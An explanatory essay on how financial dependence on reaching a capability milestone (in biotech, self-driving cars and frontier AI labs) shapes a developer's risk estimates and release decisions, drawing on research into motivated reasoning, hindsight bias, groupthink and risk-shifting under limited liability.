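# How financial dependence on a capability milestone affects a developer's safety judgment

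## What it means for a company to depend on one milestone

Milestone dependence means that a company, or a unit inside one, will fail or lose its funding unless it delivers a particular capability in time. The capability may be a drug that works in a clinical trial, a car that drives itself, or an AI model good enough to persuade investors to fund the next one. Often this concerns only the investors. It becomes a safety question when the product can hurt others, because the company that needs the milestone usually runs many of the product's tests and has a large say in when it is ready.

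A developer's safety judgment is its estimate of how dangerous its product is, together with the release and disclosure decisions based on that estimate. Financial dependence could make this judgment more or less cautious, because a company that depends entirely on one product has reason both to release it quickly and to fear an accident.

### Three features of dependence

The more of a company's value rests on one capability, the more the company depends on achieving it. Quince Therapeutics, a Californian biotech, had only one drug in development, and when it failed its trial in January 2026 the company had nothing else to sell, according to pharmaphorum's *Bankruptcy threat looms as Quince runs out of options*. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2026) uses stock-price reactions to estimate that an approved drug from a smaller listed firm brings in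 gross profits worth $2.16 billion on average. One drug can therefore make up most of a small firm's value, while a large firm has several in development. The paper also estimates that only 6.6% of small firms' drug candidates win approval, so a small firm with one early candidate should expect it to fail.

A company's runway is the time it can keep operating before its cash runs out. Quince ended 2025 with less than $6 million in cash and about $12 million in short-term investments, and it owed more than $16 million to the European Investment Bank. The investment firm RA Capital explains in *A going concern clause isn't always a concern* that listed biotechs conventionally raise money before they fall below one year of cash, so a financing round typically covers the wait for the next trial result plus a year. A company with less than a year of cash may have to state in its accounts that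 there is substantial doubt about whether it will survive the next twelve months.

A short runway matters because a company whose first attempt fails cannot afford a second. In *Ergodicity and biotech, or why expected value is a mirage*, the blogger atelfo simulated 100 biotechs that each started with $500 million, enough for slightly more than one full development program. atelfo estimates that a typical program earns $209 million on average, but about 85% of the companies went bankrupt, because most programs fail and a bankrupt company cannot start another. When the companies started with around $10 billion, almost all of them survived. The 85% is probably too high, because the simulated companies could not raise new money as real ones do.

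Companies also have some choice about how exposed they are. In another of atelfo's examples, a company with $455 million can spend all of it on a product with a 10% chance of earning $5 billion, or pick a product that has a 70% chance of failing but would fail early, at a cost of $35 million. The two have similar expected profits, but only the first puts the whole company at risk.

A unit inside a larger company also has a runway, and the parent decides how long it is. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its self-driving taxi unit, in December 2024, as Mathews reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise by then, according to Traffic Technology Today's *GM pulls the plug on Cruise robotaxi project*.

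Finally, investors may tie their money to a date or a demonstration. In AI, this condition is usually informal. A frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) can raise its next round only if its next model impresses investors. Sometimes the condition is in a contract. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that two events could oblige Amazon to pay the second part: a stock-market listing by OpenAI, or a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition is missing from the public filings. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

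Amazon had paid in full by the end of July 2026. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The contract also let Amazon invest early at its own discretion, so outsiders cannot tell from the payment whether OpenAI had reached any milestone. They knew that nearly a third of a $110 billion funding round was conditional, but not what OpenAI's staff had to deliver to guarantee the money.

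### How much is at stake

The pressure managers face usually doesn't threaten the company's survival, though they often talk as if it does. A company that loses a market to a rival, or whose executives miss a bonus, still exists the following year, can try again, and can be sued for the harm it does. A company about to run out of money has no later attempt to protect and few assets for a court to take. Limited liability increases this difference, because owners can lose no more than they invested.

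A four-grade scale keeps these situations apart:

| Grade | What happens if the milestone slips | Who is left to pay for an accident | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: slack | Some delay and cost | The company | A large drug maker with one late trial among many |
| 1: commercial pressure | Lost sales, bonuses or share price | The company | A manufacturer whose rival reaches the market first |
| 2: unit at stake | The parent closes the unit | The parent | Cruise under General Motors |
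| 3: company at stake | The company runs out of money | Nobody, beyond its remaining assets | Quince after its failed trial |

Milestone dependence begins at grade 2, where the people in the unit may lose their jobs and their life's work if it misses the milestone, while the parent company loses little. Their motives can therefore resemble those at grade 3, even though the parent's legal exposure resembles that at grade 1.

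To place a case, one can ask what insiders expected at the time would be left of the company a year after a missed milestone. The answer may change quickly. Quince raised $22 million in June 2025 and said the money would last until the middle of 2026, but one trial result then moved the company to the bottom of the table. Conditional funding alone does not put a company at grade 3, since the company may be able to pay its bills without it.

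### Where safety judgment shows

A developer's safety judgment shows in its internal risk estimate, its release date, and what it tells regulators, investors and the public. The risk estimate may be a formal probability or may just be implicit in the engineers' test reports and memos.

Everyone knows the release date, but the risk estimate normally stays private unless a court or an investigator obtains it. Disclosure is only partly visible to outsiders because companies shape it. US law requires listed companies to publish material information, but Aryal and colleagues point out that drug firms keep some discretion over what counts as "material" and "not misleading", and may delay bad news or bundle it with good news to soften the market's reaction.

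So an outsider who sees a bad release usually cannot tell whether the company misjudged the danger or judged it correctly and went ahead. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a company releases its product when

*p* × *L* < *B*,

where *p* is its own estimate of the chance of a serious accident, *L* is what the accident would cost the company, and *B* is what it gains by releasing now instead of waiting. Let the true chance be 10%, the total damage $1 billion and the gain $30 million. A company that estimates the risk correctly and would pay for all the damage expects to lose $100 million, so it waits.

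Two companies might release without waiting, for different reasons. The first has talked itself into believing that the chance is 2%. It expects to lose $20 million, less than the $30 million gain, so it releases. The second knows the chance is 10%, but it can lose only $100 million before it is bankrupt. Its expected loss is therefore $10 million, and it releases too. The two look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. An independent check of the numbers would help the first company but not the second, whose numbers are already right.

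A bad outcome can also follow a sound decision. If releasing now were worth $150 million, a company that estimated the risk correctly and had to pay for all the damage would still release, and one time in ten there would be an accident.

There are four competing views of how dependence affects safety judgment. On the belief view, the first company is typical, and dependence distorts insiders' estimates of the risk through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. On the gamble view, the second company is typical, and insiders judge the risk correctly but accept it because others bear much of the loss. On the caution view, dependence makes a company careful because one accident could end it. On the routine view, ordinary deadlines, targets and divided information explain the failures, whether or not the company's survival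 is at stake. The routine view implies that companies at grade 1 should fail in much the same way as companies at grade 3, while the other three views imply a difference.

### Why accident files mislead

Much of the evidence on these views comes from investigations of things that went wrong, which can be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it happened. The classic experiments date from 1975 and are reprinted in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Participants read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some were told nothing about the result. Others were told that one of the four had happened, which was false for most of them. In all 24 comparisons, people rated an outcome as more likely when they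 believed it had occurred, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Two further findings bear on accident reports. Knowing the outcome changed which facts people thought were important. People who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than people who believed the Gurkas had won. An engineer's worried email may likewise seem more important after a crash. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not been told the result, they still overestimated what they would have known.

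Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. An experiment closer to the work of accident investigators found a large effect. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Some judged before the flood, as if at an administrative hearing, and others after it, as if at a trial. In the first group, 24% wanted the city to hire someone to watch the bridge over the winter, while 56.9% of the second group said it should have done so, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023).

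Outcomes also affect how people rate a decision, even when they know the odds. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated a physician's decision to operate at 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Even the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count gave lower ratings after a failure. People will likewise judge the decision to release a system with a known and defensible risk more harshly if the release goes wrong.

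Selection is a separate problem that even an unbiased investigator would face. Investigators study companies that had accidents, and seldom study companies that were under equal pressure and had none. Suppose they open ten accident files and find severe financial pressure in eight. That would be strong evidence that pressure contributes to accidents if only two in ten accident-free companies were under the same pressure, but no evidence if eight in ten were. The accident files don't cover accident-free companies, so they can't show which is true.

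Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) shows how studying only successful cases can mislead. Five fast-growing economies, including South Korea and Brazil, all kept their unions weak, and many scholars had concluded from this that repressing labor helps growth. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the relationship disappeared, because governments repressed labor just as often where growth was poor. She cautioned that so simple a test could not disprove the theory, only remove the apparent support for it.

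Accident researchers have run into the same difficulty. Investigators using the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model learned to look behind an operator's mistake for causes in the organization. By 2003 Reason had doubts about how far back they were looking, as Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) recount in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*. Many systems share the same remote causes, which are present on normal days as well as when accidents happen, and a longer inquiry will always find more of them. Financial pressure is one such cause. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (National Academies, 2004) warns that where accidents are rare, as in aviation and nuclear power, investigators have few cases to compare and may be unable to tell a real precursor from a coincidence. Disputes over liability can further obscure the actual causes.

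Some of the most useful cases leave no accident file, because a company that held back a dangerous product and ran out of money appears in the records as a bankruptcy, and one that rushed and got lucky appears as a success. Documents written before anyone knew the outcome, such as test reports and internal messages, are better evidence than recollections because hindsight could not bias them. But whoever later chose which documents to quote did know the outcome, so the selection may still be biased.

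## The view that pressure changes what insiders believe

On this view, when people at a company that depends financially on reaching a capability milestone call their product safe, they usually mean it. Their need to reach the milestone affects how they interpret evidence about the product's dangers.

### Wishes need reasons

Psychologists argued for years about whether motivated reasoning exists. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because the conclusions fit what they already believed. For instance, a student with a long record of high grades has good reason to blame one failed exam on bad luck.

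In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. Each reason they find may be a good one, so they feel objective. But if they can't find any reasons, they have to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

A 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith shows this limit. They persuaded people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who had not praised the task rated it −0.45, while those who had praised it rated it 1.35. They had changed their minds, but they were still much less enthusiastic than they had claimed to be.

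People's wishes can influence their judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. Kunda reviews a study by Dunning and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to consider themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on traits with a clear meaning. The tendency weakened when the researchers supplied a definition. Safety evidence also varies in how clear it is. A battery's makers can hardly argue that it is safe if it catches fire in every test, but if it overheats in three tests out of 200, they can question the thermometer, the room conditions and whether customers would ever use it that way. Developers of new technologies should therefore be especially prone to motivated reasoning, because nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a dangerous result.

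### People who have a side

If wishes affect how people read evidence, two groups with opposite wishes should draw different conclusions from the same documents. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this on 98 business students. They randomly assigned each student to one side of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a car driver. Everyone read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted how much a judge who had read them had awarded. Accurate predictions earned money or course credit. Each pair of opposing students then had half an hour to settle, with simulated legal fees rising every five minutes.

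The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the motorcyclist's side predicted an award that was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's side predicted, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The students were assigned to sides at random, so their earlier beliefs can't explain the gap, and the objection from the 1970s doesn't apply.

The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their predictions differed by $4,676, which is too little to distinguish from zero in a group this small, and 96% of them settled. So the students could see the unfavorable evidence when someone made them look for it. Warning people about the bias had not reduced it in earlier experiments, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also found self-serving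 judgments of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Professionals, like students, can be swayed by whom they work for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which a company's accounts were at the edge of what the rules allow. Half of the auditors were told that the company had hired them, and the other half that a potential investor had. The first group approved 29% of the accounts, and the second group approved 21%. Years of experience made no difference.

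The effect is modest, and when the auditors made their own valuations, the two groups did not differ significantly. But a line of text about an imaginary client is very weak pressure compared with the risk of losing a real one, and the consent form had told the auditors that the study was about independence and bias.

A second experiment by Moore and colleagues comes closer to showing what people believed. They put 112 people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read about a company that independent experts had valued at $14 million. The advisers first gave a public opinion, and then a private one that only the experimenter would see, with a bonus if it came within $3 million of the experts' figure. In private, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Since exaggerating in private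 could only cost them money, they probably believed their figures. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

However, the advisers' pay made no significant difference. Both those on a flat fee and those who earned more when their client did were biased, so having a side seems to have been enough. With only 56 advisers spread over three pay schemes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. But if the finding is right, engineers at a rich and secure company will also be too optimistic about their own product, and financial dependence may add little, which would fit the routine view better.

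### Fear of loss

The belief view thus needs evidence that people distort their beliefs more when they have more to fear. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides some. In five experiments, a total of 1,714 participants had to identify patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They were worse at recognizing these patterns than harmless ones, especially when the patterns were ambiguous.

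The effect disappeared when people stood to gain money instead of losing it. This suggests that fear is an important cause, and is a reason to expect more distortion at a company that may close than at one whose managers hope for a bonus. Engelmann and colleagues also found that paying people more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could clear up the ambiguity. By the same logic, incentives to be right would do little to help engineers whose evidence will stay unclear however hard they look.

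The participants in these experiments were worst at seeing what they were afraid of. Engineers who also fear an accident may therefore underestimate its risk, even if that fear leads their company to buy better safeguards.

A developer that is running out of money also has to make decisions quickly. In experiments that Kunda reviews, time pressure made people rely more on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, even when they had no reason to prefer one conclusion. A team with three months of cash left may misjudge the evidence partly because it has too little time to think. But none of these experiments put anyone's livelihood at risk. They show that threats can distort judgment, but they don't measure how much more the threat of bankruptcy distorts it than the threat of a bad quarter does.

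### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a belief by never collecting the evidence against it. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes the standard experiment, which comes from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber). In the basic version, participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. They knew what the stranger would get under each option, and 74% chose the equal split.

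In another version, participants knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's. There was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were swapped, in which case taking the $6 would be better for both. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Of those who clicked and learned that the $6 would come at the stranger's expense, only 25% took it. These figures imply that about 52% of people would take the $6 at the stranger's expense when they could avoid knowing, compared with 26% when they couldn't.

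The result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, later pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in games of this kind and found that about 40% of people avoided information they could easily have had.

It is less clear what this avoidance means. Spiekermann suggests that some participants sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they aren't sure they are hurting anyone. Other people avoid information out of dread, with no selfish motive. Many refuse tests for HIV or inherited cancer risks, even where the tests are anonymous and the state pays for treatment.

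In a company, the equivalent of not clicking is not running a test. An engineer who never orders a crash test can honestly say there is no evidence of a problem. This falls between the belief view and the gamble view, because the engineer has no false belief about any result but may well suspect what the result would be. Avoiding bad results, unlike explaining them away, leaves no results in the records, only a gap in the test plan that is easy to mistake for an oversight.

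### How denial spreads through a company

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a mathematical model of when realists in a company correct the optimists and when colleagues make each other's denial worse.

In the model, a group of people work on a joint project, and each decides whether to put in effort, which has a cost. Each person's eventual payoff is

*θ* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others],

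where *θ* is the value of the project and *α* is the share of the payoff that depends on one's own work. When *α* is low, people's fates are mostly in their colleagues' hands.

Everyone then receives the same news about the project. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop working, or deny it and carry on. Denial may mean forgetting it, explaining it away or not thinking about it. Because everyone has the same information, nobody can reasonably follow the others on the grounds that they might know more.

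People then wait for the outcome with hope or dread. Denying bad news makes the wait more pleasant but leads them to waste effort on a bad project. They deny the news if the comfort matters more to them than the later loss. But they know they tend to ignore bad news, so they can't fully trust their own optimism.

Whether denial spreads depends on how colleagues' denial affects each person's own prospects. If the project is only less profitable than hoped, colleagues who ignore the bad news and keep working still do everyone some good. That makes the truth easier to face, so denial limits itself. Bénabou's example is bank staff who issue ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. But if the project now harms the group, as when a bank keeps buying toxic securities, every colleague who carries on makes the eventual losses larger. The truth becomes more frightening, so each person has more reason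 to deny it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

The effect is strongest from the top down, because a leader's mistakes can put employees out of work, while one employee's mistakes hardly affect the leader. In a simplified example, an engineer sees a worrying test result. If the product were fine, the engineer's future at the company would be worth 10. The engineer gives peace of mind now half as much weight as the eventual outcome, so denial brings comfort worth half the difference between 10 and the engineer's true prospects. Denial also brings a loss of 3, because the engineer wastes months on a faulty product.

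| Situation after the bad result | Engineer's true prospects | Comfort of denial | Cost of denial | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader accepts it and delays the product; the company survives | 6 | 2 | 3 | Accepts it |
| The leader denies it and presses on; the company later collapses | 0 | 5 | 3 | Denies it |
| The leader denies it, but the engineer can leave for a job worth 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Accepts it |
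| The leader accepts it, but the delay bankrupts the company | 0 | 5 | 3 | Denies it |

Given the same evidence and character, an engineer's response depends on whether they can leave. An engineer who can't leave copies the leader's denial because it has made the true prospects much worse, while one with another job to go to can be realistic. Denial would comfort even engineers who know their own habits and so believe in the good future with only 80% confidence. When their true prospects are 0, they would get a comfort of 4, which still outweighs the downside of denial.

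The last row of the table describes a company at grade 3, which could not survive a delay. There the engineer denies the problem even under an honest leader, because facing it means losing everything anyway. At a company that could survive a delay, a realistic leader would be enough to keep this engineer realistic. Unlike the experiment with the advisers, then, the model gives a reason to expect worse judgment where survival is at stake.

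A whole group can also settle into either state. In the version of the model without a leader, Bénabou shows that both general honesty and general denial can sustain themselves if

(1 − *q*) × (*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *θ*<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − *α*) × (−*θ*<sub>L</sub>),

where *q* is the chance of good news, and *θ*<sub>H</sub> and *θ*<sub>L</sub> are the project's value after good and bad news. People's desire for comfort must also be neither very weak nor very strong. Suppose the chance of good news is 80%, a good project is worth 10 and a bad one −20. The left side is then 6, and the condition holds as soon as more than 30% of each person's payoff depends on colleagues. Two companies with the same evidence and equally sensible staff could then reach opposite conclusions about their product.

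In Bénabou's model, very bad news often ends a group's denial, but where people's fates are closely tied it can instead drive a realistic group into denial. He says the companies most at risk work with new and complex technology that is usually profitable but occasionally disastrous, have borrowed so heavily that they could go bankrupt, and employ people who can't easily leave.

However, denial spreads this way only if the disaster would hurt insiders. If an accident would hurt strangers but leave the staff's jobs and savings intact, the leader's denial makes nothing worse for the engineer, who has no extra reason to share it. The mechanism therefore fits a drug company that would collapse after a scandal better than a factory that slowly poisons a river.

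Shared optimism can also arise without self-deception. Bénabou mentions a model by Prendergast in which employees slant their reports toward what their manager already thinks, because the manager rates them, while privately believing something else. In another model, by Van den Steen, leaders with a strong vision attract employees who already agree with them. From outside, either company would look as enthusiastic as one whose employees had deceived themselves. Telling the three apart would require knowing what employees privately believed, both now and before they joined.

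Such evidence is scarce, which makes the belief view hard to refute. When Bénabou was writing, there was no formal study of motivated reasoning across a whole firm, so he relied on case studies and official inquiries, which have the problems of hindsight and selection already described. The best substitute is evidence of what insiders do with their own money. Bénabou cites research by Cheng and colleagues on the homes of mid-level managers who worked in packaging mortgages into securities. These managers were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They probably would not have done this if they had secretly expected a crash.

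Enron's employees also kept, on average, 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's shares, and most never moved that money elsewhere, although they could have. This is good evidence that insiders can sincerely misjudge a danger when their livelihoods are at stake. But the danger in both cases was financial and threatened the insiders themselves, so these cases may not show how they would have judged a risk to strangers.

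### An unclear safety test

A safety test with an unclear result gives motivated reasoning several openings, and none of them requires anyone to lie. The team first has to decide whether to repeat the test. Engineers have good reasons to repeat a test that may have gone wrong, but a team that wants to release will look for faults mainly in the tests that the product failed. Suppose an unsafe product has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team repeats the test after each failure, up to three attempts in all, and stops at the first pass, the chance that the product gets through rises to 66%. If the team always ran three tests and went with the majority, it would be only 22%. (Both figures assume that the errors in one test are unrelated to those in the next.)

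The team can also change which failures it counts. Say it had agreed to accept at most five failures in 1,000 trials, and it counts seven. Someone notices that three of them happened in an unusually hot room, so the team leaves them out, and the remaining four are within the limit. The decision may be right, but nobody checks whether any of the 993 successes also happened under unusual conditions. As with Dunning's vague traits, a precise definition of a failure, written before the trials, would have left less room for this.

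Finally, the decision to release a product after an inconclusive test depends on whether managers place the burden of proof on safety or on danger. Managers who need the milestone will find it natural to ask for proof of danger before delaying the release.

This can account for the whole gap between the company's estimate of 2% and the true 10% in the earlier example. Suppose a team starts by putting the chance that its product will cause a serious accident at 2%. It then gets a warning that is five and a half times as likely if the product will cause an accident as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the team should now put the chance at about 10%. If it decides that the warning probably came from a fault in the test, its estimate stays at 2%.

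Making people justify their judgments is an obvious safeguard, but its effect depends on when they learn they will have to do so and whom they answer to. In experiments by Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their conclusions relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. A board that asks for a justification after the results are in may therefore get a better argument for the same mistake. Accountability can also backfire. Moore and colleagues point out that people who answer to someone with known preferences tend to move toward those preferences. Engineers who have to justify a delay to a chief executive whose company can't afford one may therefore become more optimistic.

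Expertise gives people better methods for weighing evidence, but it also helps them find reasons for the conclusion they prefer. Frenkel and Stark (2016) say in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment* that studies consistently find such biases in experts as well as laypeople. Asking reviewers to form their own opinion first doesn't reliably help. In the experiment on company accounts, half of the auditors had to work out the correct accounting themselves before they judged the client's version, and they favored the client about as much as the others did.

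A test program's records can show whether a team scrutinized bad results more than good ones. If the team repeated eight of its ten failed tests and none of its 90 passes, it probably did. But a team that knew the product was dangerous and wanted its records to look respectable would produce the same pattern.

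## The view that insiders see the danger and take the gamble

On the gamble view, a company that releases a dangerous product usually knows how dangerous it is, and goes ahead because other people would suffer most of the harm from an accident.

### Who bears the loss

The idea comes from finance. Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why large companies don't run almost entirely on borrowed money. Part of their answer was that nobody will lend $100 million to a business in which the owner has invested only $10,000, because the owner would be tempted to try long shots. The owner would keep most of the gain if one succeeded, while the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. They compared the owner's position to playing poker with borrowed money.

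Suppose a company owes $100 million and can choose between two projects. One is certain to bring in $110 million. The other brings in either $200 million or $20 million, with equal chances, so it also averages $110 million. The owners keep whatever is left after repaying the debt, which is $10 million with the safe project and an average of $50 million with the risky one. The risky project lowers the lenders' average repayment from $100 million to $60 million. The owners gain what the lenders lose, so the owners can prefer the risky project without holding any false beliefs.

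Lenders can partly protect themselves. In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, lenders who foresee a company's switch to riskier projects pay less for its debt. People who face the risk but haven't lent to the company, such as pedestrians near its self-driving car tests, can't protect themselves this way.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage has the same financial reason to be careful as someone who might cause $30,000 of damage. In the simplest version of the model, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

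*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*,

where *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the harm. A company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead. The poorer it is, the less care it takes, and below a certain point it takes none. It may also enter a business that it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

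The result depends partly on the law. If a company has to pay only when it was negligent, it can avoid liability by taking proper care, and Shavell finds that even some companies that couldn't pay for the whole harm will therefore take proper care. But a court has to know what proper care was, which is harder with a new technology.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses another qualification, from the economist Beard. If a company goes bankrupt after an accident, its victims can't collect the money it spent on prevention. This makes prevention cheaper for the owners and could even lead them to spend too much on it, although the effect is small when accidents are unlikely.

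Gambling for resurrection, a term common in banking, means taking a bad risk because the company is lost anyway unless the risk pays off. If a bank owes more than it owns, its owners will get nothing if it closes today. It may recover by making risky loans at high interest rates, and if borrowers default, the bank's creditors and the fund that insures its deposits bear the losses.

The American savings and loan crisis is a well-known example. According to Brewer (1992), the federal insurer of savings and loans spent about $55 billion during the 1980s closing or merging 546 of them, and another agency had dealt with 602 more by February 1992. Regulators had let many insolvent institutions stay open, which made the losses worse. Brewer notes that it was harder to establish how much deliberate risk-taking contributed.

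### Launching now or waiting

A milestone-dependent company faces a similar choice when making its product safer would take longer than its money is likely to last. Suppose success is worth $2 billion to the owners, including all future profits. An accident would leave the owners with nothing and do $20 billion of harm to other people. Launching now carries a 10% chance of an accident. Waiting until the product is safer would cut this to 1%, but the company has only a 30% chance of lasting that long, and if it closes, the product is worth nothing to anyone.

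The owners' expected gains are:

- launching: 0.9 × $2 billion = $1.8 billion
- waiting: 0.3 × 0.99 × $2 billion ≈ $0.59 billion

For society as a whole, the harm has to be subtracted:

- launching: 0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $20 billion = −$0.2 billion
- waiting: 0.3 × (0.99 × $2 billion − 0.01 × $20 billion) ≈ $0.53 billion

So the owners expect three times as much from launching, even though never releasing the product would be better for society than releasing it now.

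To get the general rule, let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the accident risk now, *p*<sub>1</sub> the risk after waiting, *s* the chance of surviving the wait, and *V* the value of success to the owners. They launch when (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *V* is greater than *s* × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *V*. Since *V* is on both sides, this simplifies to

1 − *p*<sub>0</sub> > *s*(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>).

Each side is the owners' chance of ending up with a successful product. In the example, they wait only if *s* is above 0.9 / 0.99, or about 91%. The rule leaves out harm to other people because the owners can't lose more than their stake in the company. They would make the same choice if an accident did $200 billion of damage instead of $20 billion.

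| Chance of surviving the wait | Owners' gain from waiting | Society's gain from waiting | What the owners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.59 billion | $0.53 billion | Launch |
| 80% | $1.58 billion | $1.42 billion | Launch |
| 95% | $1.88 billion | $1.69 billion | Wait |

(Launching is worth $1.8 billion to the owners and −$0.2 billion to society in every row.)

The 80% row shows that a company doesn't have to be desperate to take this gamble. The problem is worse when the disaster is unlikely. If the risk is 1% now and waiting would cut it to 0.1%, the owners wait only if the company's chance of surviving the delay is above 99.1%, however terrible the disaster would be.

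If an investor provides enough money to raise the company's chance of surviving from 30% to 95%, the owners wait instead, even though they have the same test results and still care nothing about strangers.

But they have little reason to look for that money. Waiting with a 95% chance of survival is worth only $81 million more to them than launching now, so they would rather launch if the extra months would cost more than that. Society would gain almost $1.9 billion from the same delay.

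A rushed launch by a company that is short of money can still be the right decision. If an accident would do $10 billion of harm, launching now would be worth $0.8 billion to society and waiting would be worth $0.56 billion. Waiting is worth less because the company would have only a 30% chance of surviving, and society would lose a useful product if it closed. With these risks, waiting is better for society only if the harm is above about $12.4 billion.

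The calculation also changes when the developer is a unit of a large company (grade 2). If the parent is rich enough to pay the whole $20 billion, its potential gains and losses match society's, so it prefers to wait, even if it will probably close the unit before the product is ready. The unit's managers may still want to launch because they would lose their jobs if the unit closed.

### How a knowing gamble would look

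If the gamble view is right, a company's private risk estimates should be fairly accurate and higher than its public ones. The company has to conceal the danger because regulators or customers who knew the true figure might stop the launch. Its behavior should also improve soon after it raises money, since it no longer needs to hurry.

The last prediction only partly separates the gamble view from the belief view, because in Bénabou's model of denial, employees also become more realistic when their company can afford a delay. A company that was gambling already had the 10% estimate in its files before the money arrived, and afterwards changes only its launch date, whereas a company that was deceiving itself raises its estimate once it can afford the delay.

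Private estimates may also be missing because a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep them out of writing. An investigator who finds no estimate of 10% therefore can't conclude that nobody made one.

### What companies do when they are close to bankruptcy

Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, tested whether companies take more risks as they approach bankruptcy. The study covers 184 American oil and gas companies, which can either explore for new reserves or drill where they know there is oil or gas. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of the others. The industry is a good place to look for gambling because a well takes only one to a few months to drill, according to Gilje's 2015 draft, so a big discovery could save a failing company in time.

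Gilje found the opposite. On average, companies spent 32% of their investment budgets on exploration. This share was about a fifth lower when a company's debts were in the top quarter of the sample, and 24% lower in the year before a bankruptcy, although the sample included only 16 bankruptcies.

To rule out the possibility that companies borrow more because they plan to be cautious, Gilje compared companies with similar debts during the energy price collapses of 1998 and 2008. Some were hit harder than others because they owned a different mix of oil and gas. The harder-hit companies, whose estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44%, cut exploration more than the comparison group, whose chance rose from 4% to 18%.

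They did so mainly where they had a lot of bank debt, had to repay it soon, or had agreed to strict financial conditions in their loans. None of the banks had restricted exploration directly, but Gilje thinks these conditions gave them indirect influence over it. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied industrial companies hit by hurricanes and found gambling where lenders had less control. Companies in moderate financial trouble moved into riskier and less valuable lines of business, while those in severe trouble did not, because they had broken the terms of their loans and their creditors had taken more control.

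Most distressed banks don't seem to gamble. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, studied American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. Distressed banks cut dividends, closed branches and raised new capital, and their risk fell over the following year. They did this in both periods even though regulation was much stricter in the second, so regulation probably isn't the whole explanation.

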